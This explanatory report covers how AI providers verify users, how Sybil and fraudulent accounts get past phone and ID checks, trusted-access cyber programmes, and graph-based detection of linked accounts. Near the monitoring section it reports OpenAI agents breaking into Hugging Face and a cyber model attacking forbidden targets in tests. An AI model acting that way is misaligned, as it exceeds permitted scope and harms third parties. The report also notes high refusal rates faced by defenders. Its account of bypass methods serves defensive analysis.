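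| Level | Minimum evidence | Where the check happens | What NIST designed it to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | Nowhere | Nothing |
| IAL1 | One fair, strong or superior piece | Online or in person | Automated mass sign-ups and invented identities |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece | Online or in person | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
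| IAL3 | As IAL2, plus a stored biometric sample such as a face image | On site, with a trained agent | Also advanced forgery and deception |

By this scale, signing up with an email address, a phone code and a payment card normally involves no identity proofing. A photographed driving licence with a matching selfie counts as one piece of strong evidence, so it can reach IAL1 but not IAL2. A passport can reach IAL2 by itself only if the check verifies its digital signature. Otherwise, NIST treats it as strong evidence, the same category as the licence.

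The guidelines cover people, not companies. They also don't address whether someone who has proved their identity should be given access. Even at IAL3, a provider would know who had come to the office but not what that person wanted the model for.

### How many errors does the standard allow?

NIST sets maximum error rates for automated checks. Document scanners may accept no more than 10 per cent of fraudulent documents and reject no more than 10 per cent of genuine ones. Face comparison may wrongly match two different people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to match the right person no more than once in 100. Online checks must let through fewer than 7 per cent of attempts to impersonate someone with a mask, photograph or similar fake.

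These limits matter at scale. Suppose a million honest people apply, and both the document scanner and the face comparison perform exactly at their limits. If the errors are independent, the share who fail at the first attempt is

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109,

or about 109,000 people. Many would pass on a second try with a better photograph. On the same assumptions, an impostor who needs both a forged document and a fake face succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.07, or seven times in a thousand. A thousand attempts would therefore produce about seven accounts, so a provider also has to limit how often people can try.

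In addition to the scan, NIST requires a comparison with official or other trusted records. This should catch a convincing licence for a person who doesn't exist, but it is less useful against a thief who has copied a real person's details.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API in April 2025. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reports that unlocking the most advanced models required a government ID, and that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies.

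OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. Under the old rule, one willing person could verify an organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* still described the old rule as in force in June 2026, so OpenAI probably changed it after that.

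OpenAI may ask for identity verification, business verification or both. For a business, it may check registration or tax records and ask about the organisation's activities or intended use of the models. An applicant who fails keeps their existing access, so the check controls only who gets additional models and features.

Anthropic began selective identity checks in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a physical photo ID and take a live selfie when they use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity, safety and compliance checks. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An earlier version of the page covered only individuals.

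Anthropic's help page would allow much wider use of identity checks than the company's spokesperson described in June. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), he said the new privacy policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

Both companies refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. NIST accepts mobile licences, even for in-person checks at its highest level, because software can verify the issuer's signature. A photograph of a plastic card is easier to collect from customers worldwide but is weaker evidence.

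A company's registration number also does not show who owns it. Anthropic needs this information to enforce its ban on firms owned from unsupported regions, but its page does not list ownership among the details organisations should have ready. Anthropic may check ownership separately, but if it does not, a new shell company with a genuine director could pass verification.

### The Sybil result

Limiting people to one account each is difficult in principle as well as in practice. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied computer networks whose participants know each other only through messages. He used the term "Sybil attack" for one participant posing as many. He proved that, without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant, such attacks are always possible except under conditions no large network could meet.

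The proof covers the ways a network might test newcomers without such an authority. In one, each identity must complete a task that takes all the capacity of a minimal computer. An attacker with ρ times that capacity can present ρ identities (rounded down). This limit holds only if the network tests every identity at once, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same computer for one test after another and create as many identities as it likes.

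Vouching doesn't reliably keep out false identities either. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, any q dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a single weak attacker can get different groups of them to vouch for different identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten needed to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker could obtain 100 identities.

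The theorem concerns networks of equals, so it does not apply directly to an AI provider. But a phone check has the same weakness as tests given one at a time, because a number that has confirmed one account may be free to confirm another later. Invitation schemes have the same weakness as vouching. If a provider required each account to be confirmed again every month with the same phone number, an operator would have to keep all its numbers. Douceur similarly suggested repeating tests of stored data.

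Providers avoid the problem by relying on another authority, usually a government. But a person can hold a passport, a driving licence and perhaps a second passport, so a provider that wants one account per person must compare people as well as documents. It can do this by comparing each new applicant's face with all the earlier ones. NIST allows such a search to find a false match once in 1,000 searches, which could flag up to 1,000 of a million honest applicants. It requires a human to review the match before anyone refuses enrolment. OpenAI does not explain how it recognises a second attempt by the same person.

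### What does it cost to pass a phone check?

An index built by Cambridge researchers tracks the daily price of a text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to their *Science* paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

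| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. That is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't separate the effect of the rules from that of other differences. Britain offers a better test, because in April 2025 it became the first country in Europe to legislate against the large banks of SIM cards that supply this market. The researchers plan to use the index to track the law's effect.

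A purchased verification may not work. When the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's verifications succeeded 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If the seller charges for failures, the average cost of a working verification is the price per attempt divided by the success rate. At $0.26 per attempt and a 21 per cent success rate, that is $1.24.

The published prices are for social networks, shops and other apps, and an AI provider may be cheaper or more expensive to get past. As a rough guide, Anthropic attributed about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in June, and that many American phone verifications would cost $6,500 at the average price. A phone check may discourage a student who wants a second free account, but it is a negligible expense for a large company.

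### When does a false account pay?

A simple model helps to compare controls. It is only an illustration, and the dollar amounts in the table are invented. Let v be what a false account earns its operator per day, d the number of days before the provider bans it, and c the cost of opening it. The account pays if

v × d > c.

| Situation | v | d | c | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone check only | $2 | 10 days | $1 | +$19 |
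| More expensive phone numbers | $2 | 10 days | $6 | +$14 |
| Document and selfie at sign-up | $2 | 10 days | $30 | −$10 |
| Low limits for new accounts | $0.20 | 10 days | $1 | +$1 |
| Ban within 12 hours | $2 | 0.5 days | $1 | $0 |
| Document and selfie, with higher limits for verified accounts | $10 | 10 days | $30 | +$70 |

An identity check at sign-up raises c, usage limits reduce v, and detection reduces d. An identity check can backfire if the provider rewards verified customers with much higher limits. As the last row shows, a verified false account can then be worth more than an unverified one, even though it costs thirty times as much to open.

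If the check comes later, as when Anthropic asks a flagged user for a passport, an operator with a cheap account can abandon the account and open another. The request then shortens d but barely changes c. Selective checks spare most honest customers, but they depend on the provider flagging the right accounts early.

Early detection also does little if the operator gets most of the value on the first day. For example, the free credit for new Anthropic accounts is worth about 50 cents to a discount reseller. That covers an average American phone verification and leaves 24 cents for other costs. With an average Japanese number, the reseller would lose $4.43. The provider could also remove the incentive by withholding the credit until the customer pays for something.

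For a laboratory collecting training data, v depends on what the answers are worth for training its own model. At the invented price of $30, identity checks on 25,000 accounts would cost $750,000, or 2.6 cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter. A company the size of Alibaba could easily pay this. It would have more trouble finding 25,000 different people willing to show their faces and documents, and each new recruit would probably cost more than the last. Limiting each person to one account is therefore a bigger obstacle to such an operator than the fee for each check.

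### Forgeries, synthetic faces and stand-ins

An applicant can defeat an identity check with a forged document, a real person's stolen details, or an invented identity that has acquired a credible history. Generative AI has made false images and video easier to produce. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every form of remote proofing, including a live video call with a trained agent, is in some way vulnerable to forged media. They require several defences but say these cannot address every case. Checking people in person removes much of this risk, but few AI companies could do that for customers around the world.

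NIST's figures are performance requirements, not measurements of how often commercial checks fail. A provider may never learn about the forgeries it misses, so a low number of detected forgeries could mean that few people try or that many succeed.

Paid stand-ins are a harder problem because the result of the check is correct. The document is genuine, the face belongs to its owner and the official records match. The person then hands the account to whoever paid them, as happens in the Chinese resale trade. Better forgery detection can't prevent this. A provider can ask the account holder for another selfie later, so the operator must keep the stand-in available, but a stand-in who is still being paid can cooperate again.

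There is little public evidence on whether AI agents can pass sign-up checks by themselves. Automated mass enrolment is older than today's agents, and NIST treats AI as a way to make familiar attacks cheaper or larger, not as a separate threat. An agent that can use a browser can presumably fill in a form and read a code sent to a mailbox or phone number that its operator controls. It has no passport or face of its own, so it would need a stolen or forged identity, or a human accomplice, to pass a document check.

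### What checks cost honest people

Identity checks require customers to hand over documents that a thief could reuse. In September 2026, IDScan, a company that checks IDs for businesses, confirmed a breach after a criminal marketplace advertised more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). IDScan gave state authorities a much lower estimate of at least 13 to 15 million stolen licences (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*), and a filing described in *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) lists 13 million people. The marketplace may have exaggerated or counted several scans of the same licence, and IDScan's investigation was still going on.

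IDScan's customers include entertainment venues and car rental firms, so the breach is not direct evidence about the checks at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the stolen scans could help someone impersonate their owners elsewhere. Every company that collects IDs adds to the material a thief might use to pass other companies' checks.

Anthropic leaves the images with its contractor, Persona, instead of storing them itself. Its staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not use them to train its models. A breach of Anthropic's own systems would therefore not expose the images, but customers depend on Persona's security, and they cannot change their faces after a theft as they could a password. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the new policy also covers templates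 of facial geometry, which some state laws may treat as biometric information.

Persona became controversial in February 2026, when researchers found 2,456 of its files on a publicly accessible test site. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), the files described 269 possible checks, including comparing a person's face with watchlists and searching for unfavourable news about them. The researchers also said Persona could keep some data for up to three years.

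Persona disputed what this meant, saying in its *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that the files held only the code that runs in a visitor's browser, with no customer data or passwords. It also said the test domain had never had a federal customer, but admitted that its policy on such files had been unclear. It later told Malwarebytes that no customer used all 269 checks. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied any relationship with the US immigration agency ICE or the data company Palantir.

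On the published evidence, the incident exposed no customers' identities. The files showed that Persona's software could check users' biometric data against government watchlists, not that it had done so for any particular platform's users. Some later coverage overstated the incident. Gizmodo wrote that Persona had been running these checks and that the discovery led the chat platform Discord to drop the company. Persona and Discord both told Fortune that Discord's trial had ended before the researchers found the files. The files did show that an identity check can go much further than confirming a name. Users of Claude or ChatGPT would need to know which checks the provider has switched on and how long the contractor keeps the results. Anthropic says on its help page that it sets the retention period, but it doesn't say there how long that is.

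In 2025, hackers had already obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users through a different contractor, 5CA, in a more serious incident.

Wrongful refusals are less visible than leaks. People may fail an identity check because they have no accepted document, have changed their name or own a poor camera. NIST therefore tells organisations to provide a way to challenge errors and encourages them to offer trained staff who can handle unusual cases. It also says face matching must perform no more than 25 per cent worse for any demographic group than it does overall.

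OpenAI tells applicants that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not give details of a decision. NIST also advises against telling applicants exactly why they failed, since a fraudster could learn from the answer. Refusing any manual override is harder to defend, because some honest people will fail every time for the same reason. OpenAI does allow retries or appeals in some cases. Anthropic lets users contact it after they run out of attempts and has an appeal form for banned accounts.

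The rule of one account per person also affects people with legitimate reasons for more than one, such as a consultant who manages accounts for two clients or a founder who runs two companies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that identity checks will frustrate some users, who may move to other providers or run their own models.

Stand-ins can also be harmed. Some know what they are selling, but others may think they are applying for a job, a deception that NIST lists as a threat. The operator may keep copies of their documents and use them elsewhere. If the account is used in a crime, investigators will find the stand-in's name first. Under OpenAI's rule, the stand-in may also be unable to verify an account of their own. Nobody appears to have counted the people harmed in these ways.

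### Proving personhood without giving a name

Some researchers want to limit accounts without collecting names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person but not which person. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks each applicant and gives them at most one credential. The holder can use it with many online services.

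In one possible design, the credential contains a secret number k that the issuer has certified without seeing it. For a service named s, the holder's device calculates a pseudonym

P = F(k, s),

where F is a function that nobody can practically reverse. It sends P with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that P comes from a certified secret, which does not reveal the secret itself. The same person always gets the same P at one service, so the service can refuse a second account or keep a banned user out. At another service, the same person gets a different P, and the two companies can't tell that the pseudonyms belong together.

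This would address Douceur's problem while exposing much less personal data. An AI provider would hold no passport images to lose, although the issuer might still hold sensitive records. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design them, describes some systems that use the pattern of the iris to recognise people who have already enrolled. These systems reduce the need for government documents but require people to trust whoever scans their eyes.

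The credential would not stop people from renting out their identities, though each person could lend only one pseudonym at each service. A person could also get credentials from several issuers unless the issuers shared enough information to prevent it. Anyone who lost the secret would need a replacement, and a careless replacement process would let people collect extra identities. Adler and colleagues also worried about unequal access to credentials and about the power issuers would gain over who can take part in online life.

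With proof of personhood alone, a provider also can't tell whether an applicant is an adult, lives in a permitted country or works for an excluded company. An issuer could certify some of these facts, letting the holder prove, for instance, that they are over 18 without giving a birth date, but it could not certify the holder's future conduct. Such credentials are more useful to a provider that wants to ration free use or keep banned people out than to one that needs to know for whom a customer is working.

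## Does checking users make it safe to offer them riskier capabilities?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use identity checks to decide who may have an account and who may get riskier help from a model. Each runs a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that ordinary users don't get. The largest are for computer security, where defenders and attackers need much the same skills.

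Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to repair it or break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why it is hard to tell defence from attack. If a provider judges only the words of the request, it has to refuse both the defender and the attacker or help both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. Trusted access lets the provider also consider who is asking.

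### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse security work less often.

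In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. One of the two requests OpenAI used to compare them was for a working demonstration of an already public flaw, which a defender might need in order to test a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered safer help such as a tool for finding affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable practice server to run it on.

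The other request was to use the attack on a named live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested ways to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it successfully on a local test service. OpenAI said this model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so users who passed the extra vetting mostly gained a model that would help with more requests.

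Nothing in the second request showed that the user had permission to attack the website. OpenAI had to rely on what it already knew about the customer, so it mattered more whether the person typing was actually that customer. From 1 June, it therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant sign-in. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems were phishing-resistant.

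### What has changed since May?

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares levels of access on an internal set of advanced security requests. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

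Blue access removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly all these requests because of its training. For the most dangerous requests, almost all of the increase in access came with Red. Blue is more useful for routine defence, which the test did not cover.

The next main model, Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of testers would get its advanced security capabilities first, and Blue users later. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered early Astra access to more Blue organisations and individual researchers in November. But OpenAI's current help page says that Blue users still get Astra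 with its standard safeguards.

| Access | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals who passed the checks in May got fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Today the same people do not get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI has therefore trusted identity checks less as its models have become more dangerous, although it said in May that it expected access to broaden.

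GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the strictest conditions. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to build working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many servers.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to partners it chose, rather than through an open application. About 50 organisations received the model in April, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that general release would need safeguards that the company had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either.

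In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetting security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which all include Mythos 5.1 and the company's other leading models but allow different tasks. According to *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), the lowest tier covers defensive work by companies, public bodies and universities. The middle tier allows simulated attacks but restricts tasks that could cause large-scale damage. The highest is for a few organisations that test the protections of power grids, air traffic, telephone networks and payments between banks. Glasswing's members moved into this tier automatically.

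OpenAI's rules control which model a customer can use and how often it refuses, while Anthropic gives every tier its best models and varies what it blocks. Anthropic's approach helps small defenders more, because they get the strongest model for ordinary defensive work. But it relies more on filters to distinguish permitted tasks from forbidden ones, a difficulty that trusted access was supposed to ease. Google's Fairwind Program goes further, giving vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails, according to Shao.

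### Does the same approach work for biology?

Providers face a similar problem in the life sciences, because a question about how a virus infects cells may come from a vaccine developer or from someone planning harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme for life-science research to offer a less restricted version to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. Anthropic's safety policy that year allowed it to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, provided other controls gave equivalent assurance. The policy's examples included vetting, monitoring and keeping logs.

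A provider can get better evidence about applicants in biology than in computer security. A laboratory biologist has an employer, a work address and often a safety committee that approves their experiments, while a good security researcher may work alone from home. A biologist who gets a dangerous answer also still needs materials and equipment, and many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the sequence. These checks are another chance to stop misuse, whereas someone with a finished software attack can run it at once.

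A mistake could do far more harm in biology, however, because a vendor can often patch a software flaw within days, but nobody can recall a virus once it has been released. The case for requiring institutional approval is therefore stronger in biology, even though this requirement excludes independent researchers.

### What does vetting buy?

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 10,000 people want advanced security help, 100 of them are malicious, and each person makes 100 requests. A check wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the honest people and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the malicious ones. These figures are invented, but the answer rates come from OpenAI's August test, in which the ordinary model answered 1.5 per cent of requests and the permissive one answered 95 per cent.

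| Who gets the permissive model? | Honest requests answered | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14,850 | 150 |
| Everyone | 940,500 | 9,500 |
| Those who pass the check | 847,935 | 1,085 |

The check keeps 90 per cent of the benefit of giving everyone the permissive model and prevents 89 per cent of the malicious answers, but it still results in seven times as many malicious answers as giving the model to nobody. Vetting therefore reduces the extra danger relative to the benefit, but does not make a permissive model as safe as a restricted one. Whether the remaining danger is acceptable depends on how much damage one malicious answer can do.

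The table also assumes that every approved account stays with its owner. If outsiders took over one in 200 of the honest people's accounts and made 100 requests from each, they would get more than 4,000 answers, compared with 950 for the ten impostors who passed the check. Beyond a certain point, a provider gains more by protecting approved accounts than by checking applicants more closely.

Like higher usage limits, approval makes an account more tempting to fake, rent or steal. Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* quotes an email in which OpenAI warned members that their access could make their accounts "more attractive targets for threat actors". Anthropic said in its February disclosure on distillation that operators of fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, though it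 gave no count. It said it had tightened verification for all three. Those operators wanted cheap or plentiful access to Claude, and a permissive cyber model would also attract criminals and intelligence services.

### Monitoring and limits on scope

Supporters of trusted access reply that checking identity is only one of the controls. OpenAI also lists account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations, each of which addresses a different weakness.

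Individual members must now sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI first gave the deadline as 1 September and later as 1 October. The key keeps out someone who has stolen a password, but it doesn't prevent the account's owner from signing in for a stranger who pays them.

For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review. Looser safeguards are off by default, and an administrator turns them on only for named staff or particular projects. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must normally come from network addresses the customer has registered, so a key leaked in published code should not work from a thief's computer. These measures would not stop an employee from misusing access from inside the company.

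Monitoring has to deal with misuse by people whose accounts are in order. Trusted access makes this harder in one respect, because a request for a working attack, which would be suspicious from an ordinary customer, is normal on a Red account. Whether the request is misuse depends on whether the customer is allowed to attack that particular system, which the prompt often doesn't show. OpenAI's rules limit customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but its published procedures rely largely on customers to state this truthfully. OpenAI could ask for more proof in some cases, such as having website owners place a code on their site, as they routinely do to prove control of it to other services.

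OpenAI does keep some limits for vetted users. In May it said that safeguards would still block them from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. It also does not grant zero data retention with Daybreak. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that permissive models might not be available for uses it could not see.

OpenAI has less of this visibility when users get access through a partner. Daybreak members may not resell access or build it into products, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that a separate partner programme lets security vendors do so. The partner knows the end customer better than OpenAI does. That may be safe if the partner checks its customers well, but each partner adds people and systems through which access could leak. Access to Mythos leaked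 this way in April, when outsiders used a contractor's account to reach it.

A well-vetted user can also cause harm without meaning to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without any malicious customer being involved. According to Riley, OpenAI later tested its cyber models by giving them a hard task surrounded by easy targets they were not allowed to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them. This large improvement came from training the model, which customer checks could not have replaced.

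### Who cannot qualify?

In April, OpenAI said it did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Its current criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI must judge this itself, and a large security company can meet the criterion more easily than an unknown researcher. OpenAI also doesn't accept individual applications for Red, which excludes independent researchers more directly, although it says it has made some exceptions.

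O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies with security budgets but leaves out the volunteers who maintain the free software those companies depend on. The volunteers then receive reports of the flaws that other people's models discover. Price is also an obstacle. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Glasswing members pay $25 per million tokens sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received. At those prices, a search that read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 5 million would cost $3,125, which few volunteers could pay regularly.

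Both companies have responded with money and services. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for Glasswing. In October it also began offering open-source projects free, regular security scans (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* invites applications from open-source maintainers, community banks, non-profits and local governments. These measures address much of the complaint about cost but do less for independence, because a maintainer who receives a scan still can't direct the model, and someone who studies other people's software may not belong to any of the favoured groups.

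Foreign organisations can join, but not on equal terms. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos. Since October, Anthropic has vetted new applicants for its highest tier together with the US government, according to 정. A power company in a country with poor US relations may therefore be unable to get into that tier, however careful its staff are. People in places where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell are excluded without any review of their work.

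The exclusions would matter less if vetted defenders used their head start to repair software that everyone uses. Mozilla has fixed many of the 81 serious Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped find, and those repairs protect people who never had access to the model. Elsewhere, repairs lag behind discoveries. Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, but Anthropic acknowledged in October that this had not yet reduced risk enough. In OpenAI's open-source project, researchers had identified 1,885 issues and maintainers had accepted 458 patches, about one for every four issues, though some of the issues may be false alarms or duplicates.

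### The missing figures

The companies publish much more about what vetted users find than about the vetting. When OpenAI referred to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, it was describing an expansion it was starting, not counting approved members. Anthropic put Glasswing's membership at about 200 organisations, but that doesn't show how many applied.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejected, for what reasons or from which countries. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether small firms and foreigners fail more often or don't apply. The companies also don't say how many approved accounts they have closed for misuse, or how many were used by someone other than the owner. OpenAI could publish both totals each year without revealing how it catches anyone, and readers could then replace the invented figure of one in 200 with a measured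 rate.

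## How can a company tell that thousands of accounts have one user?

Checking customers one at a time, however carefully, does not reveal that 25,000 of them are the same company. Usage caps don't help much either. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day and someone wants a million answers a day. With 25,000 accounts, they need only 40 requests per account, so halving the cap makes no difference to them. To slow them down, the provider would have to set the cap below 40, which would also stop ordinary programmers from working.

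The provider has to look for what the accounts have in common. In its September report, Anthropic described a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps while telling users that everyone on them was human. No single conversation revealed the deception, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Taken together, the conversations showed more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. The studio accessed Claude through many throwaway organisations as well as its employees' own accounts.

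### Which traces do accounts share?

Anthropic and the US agencies have said which kinds of evidence can link accounts, but not how much weight each kind gets. Every kind can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What may point to one operator | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many accounts use the same card | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network and device | Accounts sign in from the same addresses or machines | Students share a campus network |
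| Timing | Accounts work in step, or around the clock | A company runs scheduled jobs |
| Wording | Accounts send nearly identical prompts | People copy a popular template |
| Subject | Accounts all concentrate on one narrow skill | A class has the same homework |
| Early use | New accounts run at their maximum immediately | A firm launches a product |

In their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for that last pattern and for usage out of proportion to the subscription plan. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the agencies' more detailed advice also lists accounts used from several network addresses and coordinated behaviour across different routes to a model. The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

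An account's links to banned accounts can reveal more than its content does, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. Someone opened an account with a randomly generated email address and soon used it to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. Anthropic's biology filters did not block the work, which had a plausible medical purpose. But the operator had signed in through proxies (relay servers) that a banned group of accounts also used. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

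The wording of prompts can be just as strong a sign that accounts share one user. All the accounts in Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has reported, used one fixed prompt, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026).

### From shared traces to a graph

A provider can combine these signals by drawing a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a trace. Rare traces should count for more than common ones. A simple way to do this is to give each shared trace the weight

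w = ln(N / n),

where N is the number of accounts on the service and n is the number that have the trace. On a service with 10 million accounts, a payment card that only five accounts use has a weight of 14.5. A mobile network's address that 50,000 accounts use has a weight of 5.3. If two accounts share several traces, the provider can add the weights, provided the traces don't all have the same cause.

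Software then searches for groups with many strong lines inside them and few leading out. Forty accounts have 780 possible pairs. If strong lines join 600 of them, the group is very dense, whereas 40 accounts picked at random would have almost no strong lines between them. The graph can also connect accounts that share nothing directly. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, then A and C are linked through B. This helps investigators find the rest of a network, but it can also include honest people. For example, a freelance programmer who has used the same laptop to work for two companies might link their accounts in the graph.

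Graph methods for finding false accounts are two decades old. SybilGuard, a 2006 system cited in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025), used friendships in a social network. It relied on the assumption that false accounts could easily befriend one another but would have few ties to real people. AI customers don't befriend each other, so a provider has to build its graph from payments, devices and behaviour.

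Later work on social networks is a closer precedent. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues reported buying about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers to learn what accounts registered in bulk had in common. They used what they learned to build a test that found several million more, and Twitter disabled about 95 per cent of them. The next year, Cao and colleagues described a system at Facebook and Instagram that grouped accounts which did similar things at about the same time, and found more than two million malicious accounts in a month.

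### Why can an accurate test be wrong four times in five?

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if false accounts are rare enough. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are false. A test catches 99 per cent of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags

25,000 × 0.99 = 24,750 false accounts

and

9,975,000 × 0.01 = 99,750 honest ones.

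Only about 20 per cent of the 124,500 flagged accounts are false. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose about four honest customers for each false account it removed.

A second test helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that the provider acts only when both flag an account.

| Evidence required | False accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
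|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 24,750 | 99,750 | 20% |
| Two independent signals | 24,503 | 998 | 96% |
| Two signals, where half of the honest accounts flagged by the first also fail the second | 24,503 | 49,875 | 33% |

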